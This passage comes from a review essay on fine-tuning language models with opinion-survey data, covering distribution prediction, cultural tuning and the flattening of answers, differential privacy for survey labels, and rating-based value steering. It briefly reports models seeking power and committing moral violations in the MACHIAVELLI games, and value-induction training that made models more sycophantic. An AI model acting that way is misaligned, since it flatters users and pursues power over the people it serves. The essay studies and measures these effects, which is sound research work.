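where *F*(*k*) is the share of answers at *k* or below. For the split group, *W* is 1.45 if the model always answers 1, and 0.35 if it spreads its probability evenly. Researchers often divide by *K* − 1, the largest possible distance, which gives 0.48 and 0.12 here. Unlike the KL divergence, this measure treats "very unlikely" as a worse substitute for "very likely" than "somewhat likely" is. Suh and colleagues also tried it as the training loss and ended up with similar distances, so they kept the KL divergence, which also works for options with no natural order.

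Their dataset, SubPOP, covers 3,229 training questions from Pew polls and 22 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as region, education, income, religion and politics. This gives about 70,000 answer distributions. They tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

They report that training cut the Wasserstein distance on the Pew questions by 32 to 46% compared with the best alternatives, but their main table supports only 32 to 40%. The 46% figure may come from a different measure, the share of the gap between prompting and human sampling error that training closed, which averaged 46.7% for Llama-2-7B. That model's distance fell from 0.173, close to the 0.178 of a uniform guess, to 0.106, still well above the 0.031 from resampling the human respondents. On the General Social Survey, training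 cut the distance by 39 to 42%.

Most of this gain depends on keeping the full distribution of answers. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on only the most popular answer, the distance was 0.163, hardly better than without training. They also tried repeating each answer in proportion to its frequency, as in Group Preference Optimization, a method for predicting a new group's views from a few of its answers. With 100 copies per question, the distance fell to 0.107, which is about as good as using the answer shares directly but requires 100 times the data.

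The models also seem to have learned something about the groups, not just Americans in general. Predictions for one level of education were closer to the answers of people at nearby levels than at distant ones, even for levels left out of training. Small groups remained hard to predict. After training, the distance from the human answers was 0.159 for Muslims and 0.097 for white respondents. The Muslim respondents' answers were also much noisier, with a resampling distance of 0.089, compared with 0.012 for white respondents.

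### Predicting a population and shaping an assistant

A model that predicts the split group's distribution of answers is useful to a pollster, but an assistant that drew its advice from that distribution would tell 45% of users one thing and 40% the opposite. The survey results don't determine whether the assistant should give the more common answer, describe both or ask the user, so the designer has to decide.

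Suh and colleagues aim only at prediction and suggest using their models to pilot surveys and to find groups that need larger samples. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) likewise uses SubPOP to help estimate what a population thinks.

In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) present the largest collection of this kind. They trained three open models on about 44,000 interview dialogues and 411,000 survey records from the United States, Europe and China, then fine-tuned them on tasks such as predicting whether a respondent's attitude was positive, neutral or negative. The models were 55 to 57% accurate on that task, compared with 40 to 45% for the same models with a few examples in the prompt. Training hardly helped them predict the spread of attitudes within groups. The Wasserstein distance fell from 0.302 to 0.297 for Mistral, but rose from 0.447 to 0.458 for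 Llama and from 0.372 to 0.385 for Qwen. These differences may be noise because there were only 36 test cases, but the result fits Wu and Bodhwani's point that individuals and populations are separate targets.

### How tuning for one culture affects the others

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tried to correct a model only where it was most wrong. They built 63 personas from combinations of country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education, each matching at least ten WVS respondents. Each model answered "How important is God in your life?" 100 times per persona on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared its answers with those of the matching respondents.

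They then chose the five personas with the worst match for each model and trained it on the answers that the corresponding people most often gave to about 200 questions that weren't about religion. This took under 15 minutes per model. For Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, the five worst personas were all American, and their average distance fell by 16.8%. Slovak personas improved by 10.4%. But the distance for Chinese personas rose by 50.2%, and 20 of the 23 got worse. After training, the five worst personas were all Chinese and over 50.

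For Qwen3-4B, the five targets were all Chinese, and training made their match 13.9% worse on average.

Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that Bielik learned something about Americans that carried over to religion. A simpler explanation is that training made the models choose higher numbers. Bielik's answers moved up the scale for Chinese personas as well as American ones, even though 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1. Qwen was trained on Chinese people's answers, and its answers for its Chinese targets also moved up. With only one test question, the experiment can't distinguish knowledge of a culture from a habit of using one part of the scale. A second question on which Americans tend to choose low numbers would have helped.

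In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) asked whether cultural tuning makes a model's answers more alike. They fine-tuned six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on the WVS answers of 20 respondents from each of 14 countries, and tested them on 80 other respondents per country with the same 31 questions. Each prompt described a respondent's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. They measured "alignment" as how closely the model's answer matched that respondent's, with partial credit on ordered scales, and "diversity" as how much answers differed between personas from different countries.

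| | Before tuning | After tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 17.5–31.2 | 3.9–10.0 | 37.9 |
| Different options used per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |
| Answers matching the most common human choice | 39–42% | 48–58% | 50% |

Alignment improved in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. By the end, some models gave nearly every persona the same answer to a given question.

Some of this trade-off follows from the scoring. If a persona's details don't reveal which camp a person belongs to, the best single guess is the same for everyone who fits the persona, so improving the alignment score can mean giving up variety. But the scoring doesn't explain every case. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "Trust somewhat", while nearly all the tuned models always answered "Do not trust very much". Zhang and colleagues describe this as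 a cautious choice that stays close to most people's answers. However, "Trust somewhat" would have scored better even with partial credit, because more than half of the respondents chose it.

The measurements may also overstate the flattening, because Zhang and colleagues recorded only each model's most likely answer. Under this procedure, a model that had learned the split group's distribution perfectly would answer 1 all 100 times, and so would a model that gave the other camp's answer no probability. Reading out the probabilities, as Suh and colleagues do, would distinguish between the two.

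More variety doesn't always make answers more realistic, either. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that profiles predict about 70% of the variation in two models' answers but only 19% of the variation in real people's answers. Some of the variety that tuning removes may therefore have come from stereotyping. For example, an untuned model might exaggerate how much a person's age or country determines what they think.

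Tuning can also make models match some groups less well. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B's alignment with the Nigerian subgroup that the models matched worst fell from 51.5 to 37.6. They describe this as a failure across all model families, but after training on all 14 countries, three of the six models got worse for this subgroup and three got slightly or moderately better. All six got worse when the training data left out the United States and Australia, which would be unexpected if the problem were Western majorities outweighing everyone else.

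### Privacy and the cost of rewriting

Averaging many people's answers may not fully protect their privacy. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, fine-tuned a model on average WVS answers from different regions and showed that an attacker with access to the model could often tell which region a set of answers came from. The attack doesn't identify individuals.

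Their remedy is differential privacy, which limits how much one piece of data can affect the result. If two training sets differ in a single label, the probability of any training outcome under one set may be at most $e^\epsilon$ times its probability under the other. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 16 it is about 8.9 million, which is almost no limit.

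Qi and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 94 WVS questions 20 times. The rewrites of 75 questions made up the training set of 1,500 examples, and those of the other 19 made up the test set of 380. The label was the median answer unless stated otherwise. They replaced the trained model's text output with a classifier that picks a rating, so the experiment measures rating prediction, not how an assistant talks. The error is the average distance between the predicted and correct ratings, as a share of the scale's length.

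They compared three ways of adding noise. Randomized response, which survey researchers have used since the 1960s to ask about sensitive subjects, sometimes swaps the label *y* for another of the *K* options:

$$P(\tilde y = y) = \frac{e^\epsilon}{e^\epsilon + K - 1}, \qquad P(\tilde y = k) = \frac{1}{e^\epsilon + K - 1} \;\text{ for each } k \neq y$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the label used in training. With four options, the true label is kept 48% of the time at ε = 1 and 98% of the time at ε = 5. A swap to the far end of the scale is as likely as a swap to the neighbouring option.

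The exponential mechanism works from the individual answers instead of a finished label. It picks option *k* with probability proportional to $e^{\epsilon n_k/2}$, where $n_k$ is the number of people who chose it. For the split group, it picks option 1 about 48% of the time and option 4 about 37% at ε = 0.1, and option 1 about 92% of the time at ε = 1. With more respondents or a higher ε, it nearly always picks the most common answer.

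DP-SGD adds noise during training and leaves the labels unchanged. It caps how much each example can change the model, then adds random numbers to the combined change.

| Method (Qwen3.5-9B) | Lowest error | ε at that point |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 0.0917 | – |
| Randomized response | 0.0891 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.1289 | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 0.1453 | 513 |

The table understates how much privacy protection hurts results. At ε = 16, randomized response with four options swaps about one label in three million, so that row is effectively training without protection, and its small lead over the first row must come from chance or differences in training settings. Qi and colleagues also overstate how far the other methods fall behind the unprotected model. They report gaps of 63% for DP-SGD and 45% for the exponential mechanism, but those figures match a comparison with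 randomized response. The gaps relative to the unprotected model are 58% and 41%.

Their second experiment tested more meaningful levels of privacy protection. They trained models on answers sampled from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of response distributions by country, and measured how similar the models' distributions were to the human ones. Similarity was 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without protection. With randomized response, it was 0.748 at ε = 1 and 0.836 at ε = 5. The noise removed about 60% of the gain from training at ε = 1, but very little of it at ε = 5.

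This experiment also uses the models' probabilities, which give better evidence of flattening than single answers can. With little or no noise, the trained models put an average of 75% on their favourite option, while the most popular human answer had a share of 58%. With strong noise, the models' average fell below 51%.

The choice of label (mean, median or mode) also mattered. In theory, the mean is easiest to protect, because one person among *n* can move it by at most the length of the scale divided by *n*. One person can move a median much further. If 50 people choose 1 and 51 choose 4, a single switch moves the median from 4 to 1. Yet models trained on medians had errors as low as or lower than those trained on means, and models trained on modes did much worse than both. Qi and colleagues think this is because the mode ignores the order of the options. But they describe choosing a label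 as part of constructing the ground truth, so each model may have been tested against its own kind of label. If so, the errors show how easy each label is to predict rather than how well it represents the respondents.

The 20 rewrites of each question weaken the privacy guarantee for randomized response. Qi and colleagues define the guarantee for two training sets that differ in the label of one example, and they add noise to each example separately. But all 20 versions of a question share one label, so if the median answer to that question changes, all 20 examples change and the guarantee for the question is 20ε. At a stated ε of 1, the probability of any given output can then change by a factor of up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, instead of 2.7.

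With four options and ε = 1, somebody who sees one noisy label has a 48% chance of seeing the true one, while somebody who sees all 20 noisy labels and takes the most common has a nearly 90% chance of finding it. An attacker who has only the trained model would find this harder, but differential privacy is supposed to hold however skilled the attacker is. The exponential mechanism may not have this problem, because Qi and colleagues describe choosing its label before the rewriting, so the 20 versions would share one noisy label.

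The guarantee also applies to each question's label rather than to individual people. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that protecting everything one respondent said multiplies ε by the number of questions. That is 75ε for the 75 training questions, or up to 1,500ε for randomized response if the rewrites are counted too. In practice, one person among a thousand rarely changes a median, so the actual risk to respondents is probably far smaller than these bounds imply.

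Adding noise once per question and copying the noisy label to all of its 20 versions would make the stated ε hold for each question's label. However, a wrong label would then be wrong in every version, whereas now the correct copies can outnumber the wrong ones. Accuracy at low ε would therefore probably be worse than Qi and colleagues report.

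## Training a model directly on questionnaire ratings

Training a model on a country's average answers is meant to make it answer like people from that country. Nie and colleagues instead use the questionnaire format to train a model to rate one value lower, then test whether its moral judgments and its choices in games change as well. This is the most direct test so far of ratings as a training signal. The results differ noticeably between the August 2025 and October 2026 versions of their paper. The figures below come from the later version unless stated otherwise.

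### How the training set is built

The training set starts from 594 short descriptions of the ten Schwartz values, written by a language model. The model was told to write realistic first-person statements of at most 30 words, each about a specific action, habit or decision that reflects a narrower aim, such as being curious or having wealth. Another prompt turned a statement into one with an opposing outlook, without using words like "not" or "never". These opposites presumably work like reverse-scored items, so the tuned model can't succeed by rating every sentence on a topic low.

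The first version of the paper calls this a "scientifically validated and reliable psychometric dataset", a description that fits Schwartz's own questionnaires better than statements from a language model.

Nie and colleagues put the statements into paraphrased prompt templates, which gives 16,000 examples, or about 27 per statement. Like CultureLLM's rewrites, the templates vary the wording without adding new answers.

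The labels are the model's own ratings, except that ratings for items expressing the target value are lowered to 1. Suppose the target value is security, and the model gives a 5 to both "I check the locks before bed" and "I like choosing my own projects". The first rating changes to 1 and the second stays at 5. Without the unchanged ratings, the model could reach the lowest possible loss by answering 1 to everything.

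The experiment uses no respondents' answers, so the only new information about values is the researchers' choice of which value to lower. The experiment can therefore show whether the rating format is an effective way to change a model, but not whether people's answers are useful training data.

Each value gets its own LoRA adapter. In the first version, the adapters had rank 128, so each had eight times as many trainable parameters as a rank-16 adapter for the same matrices. Training took about three hours per value on a single A100 GPU.

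### Ratings of new statements

The three models are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B, which are small by current standards. On statements left out of training, their ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.26 to 2.57 points on the six-point scale. Ratings of the other values changed much less. In the first version, where ratings of the target value fell by 1.87 to 2.24 points, they changed by an average of 0.12 to 0.21 points in either direction.

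So the models didn't just memorize the training statements. But a model could get this result by recognizing that a sentence is about security and answering 1, which is closer to sorting sentences by topic than to caring less about security. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gives another reason for caution, reporting that changes in questionnaire scores after instruction tuning didn't carry over to what models were likely to write.

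### A test with moral dilemmas from Reddit

To test for transfer, Nie and colleagues use posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, friends had lent the writer a baby's car seat. The writer's basement flooded, the repair workers threw the seat out, and then the friends asked for it back.

GPT-4o identified the value at the centre of the conflict in each post, if there was one. It then predicted whether somebody who cares a lot about that value would answer "in the wrong", "not in the wrong" or "neutral", and did the same for somebody who cares little about it. The revised version includes a validation by human annotators. But the labels are still GPT-4o's predictions about people, and nobody tested them by giving the posts to people with high and low scores on a value questionnaire and comparing their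 verdicts.

The tuned model reads a post, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each of the three verdicts. They summarize the change from before tuning in a measure called Probability Gain:

$$G = \Delta P_{\text{low}} - \Delta P_{\text{high}} + 0.5\,\Delta P_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\Delta P$ is the probability after tuning minus the probability before. "Low" is the verdict expected from someone who cares little about the value, "high" is the verdict expected from someone who cares a lot about it, and "other" is the remaining verdict. A positive *G* means the model moved in the intended direction.

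The weight of 0.5 is meant as partial credit for a model that leaves the "high" verdict without going all the way to the "low" one. Suppose a model starts with 60% on "high", 20% on "low" and 20% on the other verdict, and tuning moves 10 percentage points of probability:

| Where the 10 points go | Gain with a weight of 0.5 | Gain with a weight of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| From "high" to "low" | 20 | 20 |
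| From "high" to the other verdict | 15 | 10 |
| From the other verdict to "low" | 5 | 10 |

The partial credit is generous because, with a weight of 0.5, moving halfway from "high" (−1) to "low" (+1) earns three quarters of the full credit.

The average gain was 5.08% for Falcon, 10.58% for Llama and 18.50% for Qwen. A model that switched from complete certainty in one verdict to complete certainty in the opposite one would score 200%, so these gains are smaller than they look. Moving about 9 percentage points of probability directly from "high" to "low" would produce a gain of 18.50%, and moving about 2.5 points would produce 5.08%.

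The generous weight doesn't explain the gains, though. Nie and colleagues repeated the analysis with a weight of 0, and two of the three averages went up slightly:

| Lowered value | Posts | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 14.7 | 24.8 | 8.6 |
| Stimulation | 13 | 10.8 | 22.4 | 34.2 |
| Hedonism | 20 | 16.2 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| Achievement | 95 | 17.1 | 18.5 | 40.8 |
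| Power | 243 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Security | 500 | 9.2 | 11.3 | 59.7 |
| Conformity | 500 | 1.7 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| Tradition | 31 | −3.0 | −4.0 | −1.2 |
| Benevolence | 500 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 13.8 |
| Universalism | 500 | 0.9 | 7.7 | 15.2 |
| Weighted average | 2,902 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 18.9 |

More than half of Qwen's average comes from security. Without the 500 security posts, the average would be about 10.4, close to Llama's. The results for stimulation, hedonism and tradition rest on a few dozen posts or fewer. The hedonism result is also odd because ratings barely moved on the held-out hedonism statements, yet verdicts on hedonism posts shifted in all three models. If the change in ratings caused the change in verdicts, we'd expect the two to change together.

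Power is probably the most important of the ten values for safety, but most of the posts behind its result are probably about looking bad in front of others. The revised version lists 243 posts under power. The first version, which used 20 narrower values, had only 28 posts about power (16 on dominance and 12 on wealth) and 215 about "face", meaning reputation and public image, which also total 243.

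The two versions also show how much the size of the effect depends on the details. The first version reported average gains of 0.87% for Falcon, 2.89% for Llama and 11.4% for Qwen, using a measure equivalent to a weight of 0. Merging the 20 values into ten could explain some of the difference, but achievement is the same value in both versions, with 95 posts each time, and its gain rose from 1.4 to 17.1 for Falcon and from 3.7 to 18.5 for Llama. For hedonism, Llama's result went from −48.7 to +15.5 on what appear to be the same 20 posts. The improvement may be partly due to the revised version's use of more training statements. I wouldn't read much into the result for any single value.

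### Why conformity didn't transfer

Lowering conformity hardly changed any model's verdicts, even with 500 test posts. The first version attributes this to a mismatch between training and test. The training statements about conformity towards other people were mostly about manners, such as saying please and thank you or smiling at strangers, but GPT-4o applied the same label to posts about family conflicts, boundaries and keeping the peace, where manners are a minor part of the problem. Dependability had no such mismatch. Its training statements were about things like keeping promises to friends, which is close to the car-seat dilemma, and all three models shifted in the intended direction.

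This explanation fits politeness, whose ratings had hardly fallen for two of the models, but it fits rule-following less well. In the first version, ratings of statements about following rules fell by more than 2 points in all three models, but the models' moral judgments on 333 posts changed little, with gains of 0.0, −0.5 and −1.3.

In the revised paper, Nie and colleagues look for the cause in how the statements are worded. Statements about achievement or self-direction tend to describe actions, with words like "choose", "pursue" and "create", while those about conformity and tradition tend to describe restraint or keeping things as they are, with words like "follow", "obey" and "preserve". The researchers made word lists for both styles and had a language model rewrite statements into the other style without changing the value expressed. They conclude that transfer depends partly on how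 the training data frames a value.

The two kinds of rewrite aren't mirror images, however. When making a statement less active, the language model had to keep its original target, setting and beneficiary. When making one more active, it only had to keep the value and the broad meaning, and its instructions were to prefer concrete behaviour, such as things the speaker builds, organizes or protects. A rewritten statement may therefore work better because it describes a more specific situation, rather than because it uses an active verb. ("Protect" is also on the list of restraint words, so a rewrite that follows the instructions can still count as restrained.)

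The results for security also count against the wording explanation. The list of restraint words includes "safe", "secure", "stable" and "protect", which are hard to avoid in statements about security. Yet security produced by far the largest shift in Qwen and a clear one in the other two models. The statements' similarity to the test dilemmas may matter more than how active they sound.

### Raising a value instead of lowering it

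Nie and colleagues also trained adapters to raise each value. Lowering a value is convenient for an experiment, but most designers would want to raise one such as benevolence. For these adapters, a negative Probability Gain is the desired result. The averages were −0.61 for Falcon, −3.61 for Llama and −2.11 for Qwen, which are much smaller shifts than the downward ones.

This is probably because the models already rate most of these agreeable statements highly. If the baseline rating is 5 on a six-point scale, raising it to the maximum changes the label by 1 point, while lowering it to the minimum changes it by 4. The training data for an upward shift therefore barely differs from the model's existing answers.

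The upward results also cast doubt on some of the downward ones. Raising security moved Qwen's verdicts by +2.5, in the same direction as lowering it did. The same happened with universalism in Qwen (+2.5) and security in Falcon (+2.1). If training in opposite directions has the same effect, at least part of that effect has nothing to do with the value. For example, training might make verdicts against the writer more likely, which would count as a gain wherever that is the "low" verdict. Running the security adapter on posts about other values would help separate the two explanations.

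Tests of general ability wouldn't detect a drift like this. Nie and colleagues use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model can keep its scores on both while becoming harsher towards everyone who asks it for a verdict.

### Choices in text adventures

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games, requires a long series of choices rather than a one-word verdict on a Reddit post. At each step the model reads a scene and replies with the number of an action. The prompt contains instructions to complete achievements and collect points, and doesn't mention ethics. The benchmark scores the player on how much power it seeks, how much suffering it causes ("disutility") and how many moral violations, such as lying or stealing, it commits.

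For this test, Nie and colleagues changed several values at once. They designed one profile to maximize the game score, with high power and low conformity, and three others to minimize power-seeking, violations and disutility. The comparison model is the same model after training on its own unaltered ratings, which is a good control because it has had the same kind of practice at outputting digits. The table gives the first version's averages over five runs per profile. Each row shows the score that the profile was meant to improve:

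| Aim of the profile | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Falcon3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher game score | 113.7 → 107.4 | 117.9 → 112.1 | 104.9 → 111.2 |
| Less power-seeking | 94.3 → 96.6 | 128.3 → 102.2 | 93.9 → 94.2 |
| Fewer violations | 88.5 → 91.7 | 97.3 → 93.0 | 86.5 → 85.9 |
| Less disutility | 96.4 → 93.9 | 193.5 → 141.3 | 94.7 → 98.3 |

Six of the twelve scores moved in the intended direction, the number expected by chance. Only Qwen's three reductions in harm were larger than the standard deviation between runs. All four profiles increased Llama's violations, including the one designed to reduce them. The profile meant to produce a high game score made Llama more ruthless, as its high power and low conformity ratings would suggest, but Llama scored fewer points.

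Even Qwen's large reduction in power-seeking came entirely from one of the power score's four subscores, "utility", which fell from 184.8 to 103.6. The subscores for money, physical power and social power all rose slightly. The disutility score fell from 193.5 to 102.0 under the same profile. The untuned values of both scores are far above anything else in the table, so a few games in which the comparison model behaved very badly might account for most of the difference. Qwen probably did change its behaviour in those games.

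### Why the comparison with DPO settles little

Nie and colleagues also tried DPO and activation steering, using the same value descriptions. They tested steering both at the attention layers and at whole blocks of the network. On the Reddit posts, neither method came close to training on ratings:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on ratings | 10.54 | 18.33 |
| DPO | −3.48 | 0.33 |
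| Steering, attention layers | 0.73 | 1.17 |
| Steering, whole blocks | 0.92 | −0.33 |

Most results were near zero or negative, though some individual values were exceptions. DPO shifted Qwen's verdicts on universalism by 8.3 points, and steering at the attention layers shifted its verdicts on security by 8.1 points.

The DPO pairs came from the value statements, so they contain no judgments by people who compared two replies to a real request. This way of turning statements into pairs evidently didn't work, but that doesn't show that ratings are better training data than preferences.

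The test format also favours training on ratings. A model trained on ratings learns to read a text and output one short answer from a fixed set, which is the same task as the Reddit test. DPO on longer text mostly changes how a model writes, and a one-word verdict may not show that change.

Training on real preference datasets can instil values in a model. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) combined four such datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer 2 and PKU-SafeRLHF. A language model listed the values each response expressed, such as honesty, empathy or curiosity. For each of 15 values, Arora and colleagues kept the pairs in which exactly one response expressed the value, and flipped labels where necessary so that this response was always the preferred one. The resulting sets ranged from 637 pairs (for violence) to 66,509 (for empathy).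 They then used DPO to train eight models of 8 to 13 billion parameters on each set.

They then had the models write responses to 6,360 prompts about political topics. The trained-in values generally appeared more often in the responses, as did related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on each of the 15 values, including violence and deception, made the models more validating and sycophantic and their language more human-like. Nie and colleagues' drift measure wouldn't detect side effects like these, because it covers only ratings of the other Schwartz values.

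This evidence has weaknesses too. The researchers used the same method for detecting values to build the training sets and score the results, so a model could score well by learning whatever triggers that method. Human annotators found the intended value in 77% of the sampled responses on average, but in only 38% of those meant to show empathy, perhaps because they expect every assistant to be empathetic. The researchers' main illustration, for a Mistral model, combines DPO with a system prompt used to elicit the value. Still, the experiment makes it hard to blame DPO itself for the poor results in Nie and colleagues' comparison.

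Arora and colleagues also question whether Schwartz's values suit language models at all. A statement like "I want to be spoiled" assumes a speaker who can enjoy things. They propose instead to define a value by how it shows up in a reply, such as defining curiosity as asking follow-up questions. This brings the training data closer to the behaviour a designer wants, but it gives up the decades of human data on Schwartz's values.

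### The same kind of training with real people's answers

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models on human ratings from the World Values Survey in 12 countries to predict people's answers. Each prompt describes one respondent in about 60 words, including age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and position on two broad cultural scales, and the target is that person's rating. Ziaei trained on 100,000 answers to 15 questions and tested on 10,000 answers to six other questions.

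| Model | Exact matches | Spread compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, untuned | 38.4% | 0.73 |
| with SFT | 52.9% | 0.68 |
| with DPO | 53.0% | 0.62 |
| Tulu 3 70B, before survey training | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| with DPO | 57.9% | 0.50 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers to the same question in the same country, so 1 is ideal. DPO did as well as SFT on exact matches. Its training pairs follow an earlier method that contrasts respondents from different backgrounds who answered the same question differently. DPO can learn from questionnaire data when its pairs are based on real disagreements between people, at least when the test also uses ratings.

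The tuned Qwen models are only about as accurate as always giving each question's most common answer, which would be right 52.6% of the time. The prompts may also reveal part of some answers, because one of the two cultural scales normally includes the respondent's view of homosexuality, which is the subject of one of the six test questions.

Tuning made the answers more uniform, as in the cultural-tuning experiments of Zhang and colleagues. To check whether this came only from recording each model's most likely answer, Ziaei also sampled answers from the models' full probabilities. For Tulu, only 3.7% of answers changed and the spread rose from 0.50 to 0.51, so the loss of variety in these models is real. The loss was also very uneven across countries. Tulu kept 70 to 87% of the human spread in Western countries but only 11% in Nigeria.

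Ziaei then tried reinforcement learning on Qwen. Rewarding the model for exact matches changed almost nothing. A reward designed around the distribution of answers raised accuracy to 47.5% but cut the spread to 0.21, the opposite of its intended effect. Mixing in answers from a model without this training helped somewhat, raising Tulu's spread from 0.51 to 0.62 on held-out data, but the spread for Nigeria still reached only 0.36.

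Most of the uniformity arises before survey training. The base model behind Tulu had a spread of 1.22, more than people have. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the step that turns it into an assistant, cut this to 0.59. Nie and colleagues' method takes its labels from assistant models' own ratings, so the labels come from models that have already lost much of the variety in human answers.

### Measuring first, then choosing how to intervene

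In September 2026, another group of researchers used the WVS and Schwartz's theory both to measure models' values and to decide how to change them. They put 242 WVS questions to 106 models, each in 625 contexts that varied economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank. They converted every answer to a number between 0 and 1, then averaged these for each Schwartz value, which gave each model ten scores. They did the same for about 95,000 human respondents.

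The models' profiles were tightly clustered and far from the human average. The typical distance between people was 0.527, while open models were 0.752 from the human average and closed models were 0.984 from it.

The accuracy of these profiles depends on matching each question to the right values. Five language models decided by majority vote which values each question measures. All five chose stimulation and conformity for the question about how important friends are in the respondent's life, but Schwartz's theory places care for people close to you under benevolence. The researchers treat unanimous votes as the most reliable, but here the five models seem to have made the same mistake.

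The researchers rank four ways to change a value, from the fewest resources required to the most: a prompt, step-by-step reasoning before the answer, fine-tuning with SFT or DPO, and further pre-training on selected texts. They recommend the first one that shifts the score by more than a threshold, which they base on typical differences between countries. They applied this method to ten values in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. A prompt was enough for most values, but some, including power, needed fine-tuning in both models.

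SFT produced a larger shift than DPO in 19 of the 20 cases, which is consistent with Nie and colleagues' comparison. However, the measure includes only the size of a shift, so a change in the wrong direction would also count as success.

The researchers tested their recommendations on PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the preference corpora that Arora and colleagues used. The recommended intervention was the least demanding effective one in 14 of 20 cases, or 70%. But a prompt was the least demanding effective option in 17 of the 20, so always choosing a prompt would have been right 85% of the time without any measurements. The test also isn't fully independent, since its DPO shifts match the original ones to three decimal places in all 20 cases.

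## Turning survey answers into preference pairs

Training a model on ratings may change its ratings without changing its advice. The alternative is to turn the survey answers into advice before training. Agarwal and colleagues did this on a large scale, building the PLURAL dataset from the Integrated Values Survey and then training models on it with DPO.

### What someone has to invent

A survey answer has a question and a chosen option, but not the two written replies that DPO compares. You can make a pair from the options alone, as Ziaei did with respondents who gave different ratings, but the model still learns which number to output.

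To train a model to give advice based on a survey answer, someone has to write a situation in which the answer matters, a reply that fits the answer, and one that contradicts it. The contradicting reply has to be one a sensible person could give. If it's rude or badly written, the model can lower the loss by learning to be polite or fluent instead of learning the respondent's values. DPO also trains the model on any other consistent difference between the replies, including length.

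The situation is probably the hardest part, because people's general priorities don't determine what they would do in a particular case. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in a 21-item questionnaire on the Schwartz values, then rank the values that mattered to them in concrete situations. The questionnaire put pairs of values in the same order as the person's own ranking about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

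Some of this weakness may be measurement error, since 21 items measure ten values only roughly and a language model had to match the values people named to Schwartz's ten. But priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity got more weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153). In questions about personal life choices, self-direction got much more weight than conformity (0.361 against 0.115).

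### Which questions and respondents PLURAL uses

The Integrated Values Survey stores every question separately, even when interviewers asked several together. Agarwal and colleagues put them back into 59 groups. A model that writes a scenario then receives a person's answers about the importance of family, work and leisure together, which show more about their priorities than any single answer.

Two of the researchers labelled each group of questions as prescriptive, descriptive or primitive to find those about what people ought to do. These categories come from the psychologist Milton Rokeach. Prescriptive beliefs also include views on which goals are worth pursuing, and primitive beliefs are basic convictions about oneself and the universe, such as belief in God. The two researchers agreed on 80% of the groups. They kept the 35 that at least one of them had labelled prescriptive, then reviewed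 the other 24 and restored six, for a final total of 41.

This filter is lenient, and some questions that passed still ask respondents to describe themselves. Agarwal and colleagues cite putting family before leisure as an example of a prescriptive belief, but the survey asks how important family is in the respondent's own life. The answers have the same problem as Ana's rating about parties.

PLURAL includes 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, sampled to reflect each country's mix of sex, age and education. Simulations showed that a sample of this size almost always comes within 5 percentage points of that mix. However, even with a representative sample, the margin of error on answers from 100 respondents is about 10 percentage points.

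### How the pairs are written

A language model reads a respondent's profile and answers, then writes five examples for each question group. Each example is a request for advice with two opposing replies. The model is instructed to write specific, realistic scenarios that don't simply repeat the survey question. It is also instructed to take sides, and to make a strong case for the options that the respondent rejected.

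These first replies are short. In a second step, a model receives the request and one reply, then writes a longer, convincing answer that takes the same position. Agarwal and colleagues pick this model at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2, so that no one model's style dominates. All the text is in English, so differences between languages aren't mistaken for differences in values.

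One of the resulting pairs is based on the answers of a Brazilian woman in her fifties. In the invented request, a factory worker whose workplace has had two accidents in a month asks whether to join an unofficial strike. The preferred reply advises against it and suggests reporting the danger to the company or a regulator, while the dispreferred one argues for striking. The woman presumably answered in the survey that she wouldn't join an unofficial strike. But nobody asked her about a factory where people were getting hurt, and the danger could easily change her mind.

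The preferred reply in this pair also appeals to "the position you've shared", although the worker hasn't shared one. The phrase probably carried over from the second step, where the model received a position to defend.

Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 random examples by hand and judged that 49 fitted the survey answers and 39 reflected the respondent's demographics. Mistakes included Western names in a Malaysian scenario and a cannabis shop in Japan, where cannabis is illegal. They also compared the requests written for respondents with similar profiles and values. Only 3.3% of 150,070 pairs were very close in meaning, so the models didn't keep reusing the same few stories.

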